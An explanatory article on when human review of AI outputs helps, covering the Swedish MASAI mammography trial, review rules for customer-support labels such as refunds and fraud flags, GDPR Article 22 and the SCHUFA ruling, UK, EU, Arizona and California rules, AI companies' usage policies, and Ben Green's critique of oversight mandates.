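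The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups, and 105,915 remained in the analysis. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026). The detection figures in the first row below come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
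|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening fails to find and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They were the main outcome because they show what the readers missed. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, but it narrowly rules out an increase of 20%, the margin the researchers had set in advance.

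The screen-reading workload fell by 44.2%. If that figure counts readings, radiologists made about 112 readings for every 100 women instead of 200. Going by the sensitivity figures, the whole arrangement had a higher catch rate, and false alarms didn't increase.

We can't tell how much of this came from the routing, because radiologists in the AI group also had the software's help in finding cancers. That help could explain the higher detection rate even if the choice between one reader and two contributed nothing.

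#### Why it worked

The score changed how much human reading each woman got, but every woman got some. That mattered because the score often failed to pick out interval cancers. Norwegian data in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* show that the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but still only 44.5% of interval cancers. Under the trial's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single radiologist.

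A human reading may not be essential to that result. In ScreenTrustCAD, another trial covered in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, but establishing this required a trial that compared them.

It also helped that the score concentrated most detectable cancers in one group, and that the readers were specialists looking for one thing in one kind of image. The trial counted the cancers that turned up later, so the researchers learned about missed cancers as well as detected ones, and it had a control group for comparison. It began cautiously, with an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, the researchers presented as evidence that detection hadn't declined.

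Support systems share few of these conditions. Usually nobody checks a high-confidence label, whereas a person still read each low-risk mammogram. Support workers look for many kinds of error while answering customers, and the topics change whenever the company launches a product. Most companies have never measured how many errors fall in the low-confidence group, and they don't follow up with customers whose emails were handled by software alone.

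A company could reproduce some of them. For drafts about insurance claims, it could have one worker read every draft and a second read the riskiest tenth. It could count customers who write back within two weeks about the same problem, as MASAI counted interval cancers, although this would miss customers who give up. It could also assign emails at random to the old process or the new one for a month before moving all of them to the new one.

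### Sorting six outputs

The same software often handles outputs with very different stakes. Zendesk's built-in actions for its auto assist include changing a ticket's priority and refunding an entire Shopify order. The table shows one way a company like the one in the double-charge example could treat six common outputs. The right treatment for a real company depends on its own error rates and losses.

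| Output | Effect of an error | Suggested review |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Customer acts on wrong information | A worker sends it |
| Refund | Money goes to the wrong person, or a customer goes without | Automatic within strict limits; a worker decides the rest |
| Priority | An urgent email waits | Automatic, with extra checks on "low" |
| Language | Wrong team gets the email | Automatic, with random checks |
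| Fraud flag | Company blocks an honest customer | A worker decides before anything happens |
| Report-only sentiment | A chart is slightly off | Random sample only |

Replies vary too much for a single review rule. A company might let software answer questions about opening hours once a random sample has shown that errors are rare. A worker should read replies that refuse money, interpret a contract or explain how to delete something, whatever their confidence score.

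Fixed limits on the card, the amount and the daily total work well for refunds because they cap the loss. Automatic payment of small refunds goes against Zendesk's advice and makes sense only if the payment software enforces the limits itself. A person should also see any refund the system would refuse, since a wrong refusal costs the customer money and the company may never hear about it.

Wrongly marking an email "low" priority can do far more harm than wrongly marking it "urgent", because it can make someone miss her rent, while a wrong "urgent" wastes a minute of a worker's time. The company could therefore check only the "low" emails that mention a deadline, a payment or a lost account, which a simple word search can find. The email about the double charge mentioned a deadline and a payment. Checking a random sample of the other "low" emails would show what the word search misses.

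Language is the easiest label to automate, because whoever opens a German email labelled "Dutch" will see the mistake at once and can forward the email. The exception is email in languages the model doesn't support, which a rule should send to a person.

A fraud flag needs human review even if the model is very accurate. Suppose 50 of 10,000 customers are committing fraud, and the model flags 45 of them along with 1% of the honest customers, or about 100 people. It is right about 99% of customers, but roughly 69% of those it flags are innocent. The error rate among the flags is what matters for review, and at 69% almost any careful review is worthwhile, especially with only about 145 cases to read. The reviewer needs evidence beyond the flag, since investigators in Michigan who relied on the same averaged wages as the computer repeated its mistakes.

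Nobody needs to check sentiment values one by one if they only feed a monthly chart. Someone should check a few hundred at random when the company turns the feature on and again when the vendor changes the model. If a colleague later builds a routing rule on the sentiment field, the field needs the same review as priority.

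## What laws and AI companies count as human review

A company may have to provide human review even when the review costs more than it saves, because some laws restrict decisions that software makes alone and AI companies put conditions on how their customers use their models. The rules on automated decisions matter most for labels, because a person already has to send a draft, while a label can decide a customer's case without anyone noticing that a decision was made.

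### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22.

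The EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a stored score can be such a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a person known in the case as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, saying the details were a trade secret and that lenders made the decisions.

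In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges read "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's statement that a low score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases" (quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*).

The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how the score worked.

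According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the ruling treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The article covers companies that supply scores as well as those that use them. SCHUFA's score was only shown to the banks, but they followed it so consistently that the court treated it much like a label that software acts on.

### A fraud flag on a support account

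Suppose a model marks a customer's account as "possible fraud", and a support worker who sees the flag refuses the customer's refund request. Over the past three months, workers have refused 96% of requests from flagged customers and 5% of requests from everyone else. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the flag could count as the decision, even though a worker clicked "Refuse" each time.

It's uncertain whether a court would agree, partly because a refund is usually much less important than a loan. Refusing a £48 refund may not affect most people significantly enough, although it could affect someone who needs the money for rent. Freezing an account that holds a customer's savings is a much clearer case. If the company owes the customer the refund under its contract, refusing it might also count as a legal effect.

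Part of the court's reasoning in the SCHUFA case depended on the involvement of two organisations. A support company that produces its own flags can explain both the flag and the refusal, so there is no similar gap in explanation. The analogy is closer if the company buys its flags from a fraud-detection firm that keeps its method secret.

It is also unclear how strongly workers must rely on a flag for it to count as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court concluded the score was a decision based on a factual finding about how banks used it. The judgment gives no percentage. Refusals in 96% of flagged cases look like "almost all", but a rate of 70% would be much harder to classify.

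A high refusal rate could also mean that the flags are accurate and the workers check them properly. The company would have a stronger case if its records showed what each worker looked at, such as the delivery address or earlier disputed payments.

### What makes involvement meaningful in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules apply from 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

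The Act makes it easier for companies to let software decide. The main restriction now concerns decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, a company can generally rely on software alone if it has a lawful reason to use the data and provides four safeguards. It must:

- give the person information about the decision
- let her make representations
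- let her obtain human intervention
- let her contest the decision.

The UK's data protection regulator, until recently the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

The Act gives little detail on what makes human involvement meaningful. Anyone assessing whether it is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can also make regulations that specify what does or doesn't count.

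ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a more useful test. A person must have real influence over the decision before it is applied, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate doesn't meet the test.

These conditions resemble the ones that make a send step useful. A worker who needs a manager's permission to overrule a fraud flag may lack authority, and one who can't see the payment history may lack the information to judge the flag. Timing also matters. If software freezes an account on Wednesday and a worker can unfreeze it on Monday, her review comes after the decision. It could provide the human intervention that the safeguards require, but the original decision would still be solely automated.

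Not every automatic label falls under these rules. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, a "decision" can be any conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. This definition is broad enough to include many labels. But the rules apply only if the decision is also about a person and has a legal or similarly significant effect, so they don't cover a monthly sentiment chart.

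The same Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. An officer who could have opened a file but never did might be enough to pass this test, but a company with the same arrangement would probably fail the ordinary one.

The ICO (2026) consulted on new draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May, and the previous version will remain available until the new one is final (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The draft's accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

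The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator is now collecting evidence on AI agents for a future statutory code. The regulator expects companies to set permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to the risk, and it cites human approval of high-risk actions as one emerging approach. A company could then let an AI agent look up parcels on its own but require a worker's approval before it closes an account.

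### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR restricts certain decisions, while the EU AI Act (2024) also regulates how companies design the systems behind them. Its Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

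Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system makes recommendations. Awareness may not reduce this bias much. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, professionals followed a biased AI as often as a fair one, even though researchers had warned them about it.

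The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a provider could add a warning, an override button and a training course without measuring whether reviewers notice errors. A regulator might still question whether such oversight was effective.

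The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Two reviewers who see the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake.

Most customer-support labels aren't high-risk under the Act. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but that entry exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. The flag in the support example could therefore be an automated decision under the GDPR without Article 14 applying to it. The Act also exempts some narrow procedural tasks in otherwise high-risk areas, such as sorting incoming documents into categories, unless the system profiles people.

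The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply to most listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to the decisions themselves.

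### Arizona's rule on health claims

Some US states have review rules for particular decisions. Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". A similar rule covers refusals to authorise treatment in advance.

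Arizona's law lets insurers use AI to deny claims on medical grounds as long as a medical director reviews each denial. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents the law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker, but the enacted text never mentions AI. The Legislature had earlier considered a House version that would have barred insurers from using AI for these denials.

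The law is broader in one respect because it doesn't mention AI. A director also can't simply accept a recommendation from a nurse, an outside contractor or an old rule-based program. The bulk sign-offs that former Cigna doctors described would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for individual review.

But the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't specify which records the director must read. A director who spends 20 seconds on each case and agrees with the software 99% of the time could claim to have complied. The law also lets insurers approve claims automatically, which makes sense because an approval doesn't deprive the patient of treatment. The law doesn't cover denials on other grounds, such as a missed filing deadline.

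### California's rule on firing

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or can't corroborate it. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

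The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*).

Suppose, for example, that a company labels the sentiment of every customer support conversation for a monthly chart, then starts combining the labels into a score for each support worker and dismisses the worker with the lowest score. Under the rule, a manager would have to corroborate the decision, perhaps by reading the conversations or talking to the worker's colleagues.

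However, the law allows the reviewer to corroborate a decision with the same data the system used. If the model mistook customers' anger about a price rise for anger at the worker, a manager who looked only at the sentiment labels would find the same pattern and confirm the mistake. Michigan's investigators had this problem when they relied on the same averaged wages as the computer. A manager who read the conversations would be much more likely to find the cause.

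The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can ask for a description of her data that the system used. The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might claim the score was only one factor. But once someone shows in a case that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it either didn't rely primarily on the system or followed the rules.

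The law's enforcement provisions may limit its effect. The penalty is $500 per violation. Successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

A company that builds on a commercial AI model must also follow the supplier's usage policy. The two policies compared here are Anthropic's, as revised in September 2025, and OpenAI's, as revised in October 2025. Both companies change their policies from time to time, so customers should check the current wording before relying on these details.

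| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Consumer-facing uses in areas such as law, health, insurance, finance, employment and housing | High-stakes decisions in many of the same areas, plus personal advice that requires a licence |
| Reviewer | A qualified professional in the field | A licensed professional for advice; a human for decisions |
| Moment of review | Before the customer shares the content or finalises the decision | Not specified |
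| Internal labels | Covered if they amount to a decision that directly affects a consumer | Covered if they automate a high-stakes decision |

Anthropic's rule is more exact than OpenAI's about who reviews and when. If an insurer uses Claude to draft a letter refusing a claim, someone qualified in insurance has to check it before it goes out. OpenAI's policy bars customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review", but it doesn't require the reviewer to have a particular qualification or specify whether the review can come shortly after the decision.

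Both rules also apply to output that customers don't see. If an insurer used a model to write "deny" in a database and then let software reject the claim, it would still be making an insurance decision. An internal sentiment chart wouldn't normally be covered. It is less clear whether the rules cover a label that only influences a decision, such as a "low priority" tag that delays an urgent claim by a week, because neither policy has an equivalent of the SCHUFA test.

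Most of the support examples also fall outside these requirements. An email about a forgotten password isn't high-stakes, and neither policy clearly covers an ordinary £48 refund. A fraud flag that cuts off a customer's access to her money might fall under finance, depending on the product and the effect.

The companies' developer guidance goes further than their policies, but it is mostly recommendations. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to have a human review outputs before use wherever possible, and to give the reviewer the information needed to check them, such as the original notes for a summary. A reviewer checking a support draft would likewise need the customer's email.

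Anthropic's guidance on computer use recommends that a person confirm an AI agent's actions when they have meaningful consequences, such as financial transactions. OpenAI's guidance on building agents recommends human approval even for some actions that only read data. That protects against an agent reading something it shouldn't, but it also gives people more requests to approve by reflex. In an experiment by Anthropic, most testers approved a dangerous command.

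### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they depended on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Research on how people use algorithmic advice suggests that they often can't.

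His second argument is that if people can't do the job, requiring them to do it creates a false sense of security. An agency can promise that a human will make the final decision, and so adopt a system that would otherwise be too controversial. When the system causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that person, who had little chance of preventing it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

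Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. Under this proposal, the public would then have a say in whether the agency goes ahead. For a benefits office, the evidence could include a trial in which errors are deliberately added to the cases investigators review. If investigators caught only 15% of the wrong fraud findings, the office couldn't honestly present their review as an adequate safeguard.

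Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people can never review AI well. Specialists in the Swedish breast-screening trial worked effectively with an AI system, and people in the bird-identification experiment corrected many of its mistakes. These results are reasons to test each arrangement, as he recommends, but they don't justify a general rule that assumes review will work.

#### The accountability reply

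The best reply to Green is that review has purposes besides catching errors. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation needs someone who can explain the refusal, listen to her objections and change the result, and she needs to know who is responsible. A medical director who misses most errors can still meet these needs, but if no person made the decision, she may have no one to turn to.

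This argument is serious because every system will have errors and people have an interest in being able to challenge decisions about their lives. But it depends on what the reviewer does after the decision. A doctor who signs a denial in one second hasn't learned any reasons to give the patient. If the insurer never tells the patient the doctor's name, or the doctor can't reopen the case, the signature provides little accountability.

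The right to contest a decision also helps only if people use it. Michigan eventually reversed about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, including thousands in which an investigator had taken part.

Human review before a decision can remove some legal rights to contest it. The UK safeguards apply only to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company that adds a meaningful human reviewer no longer has to offer them. A customer harmed by a careful reviewer's mistake may therefore have fewer rights under these provisions than one harmed by software alone, though other laws or the company's complaints process may still help.

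People can also contest an AI's output that no one reviewed beforehand. Jake Moffatt held Air Canada accountable for its chatbot's mistake, even though no person had to send the chatbot's answers and no one was named as their reviewer.

Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds, and every customer who appeals gets her money.

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals that remain |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 30%; one in ten of the remaining customers appeals | 630 |
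| No prior review; half the customers appeal | 500 |
| Reviewers catch 30%; half the remaining customers appeal | 350 |

These invented figures show why a company shouldn't treat review and appeals as substitutes. An appeal process that people know about and can easily use may correct more errors than a weak reviewer, but only after the customer has been refused and has objected. That may be acceptable for a £48 refund, but not for an urgent operation.

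The reply is therefore a good argument for giving people notice, reasons and a way to appeal to someone who can reverse the decision. California's law requires a notice and a human contact but doesn't guarantee an appeal. The reply is a much weaker argument for requiring human approval before every decision, and it doesn't address Green's complaint about organisations that use such approvals as proof that a system is safe.
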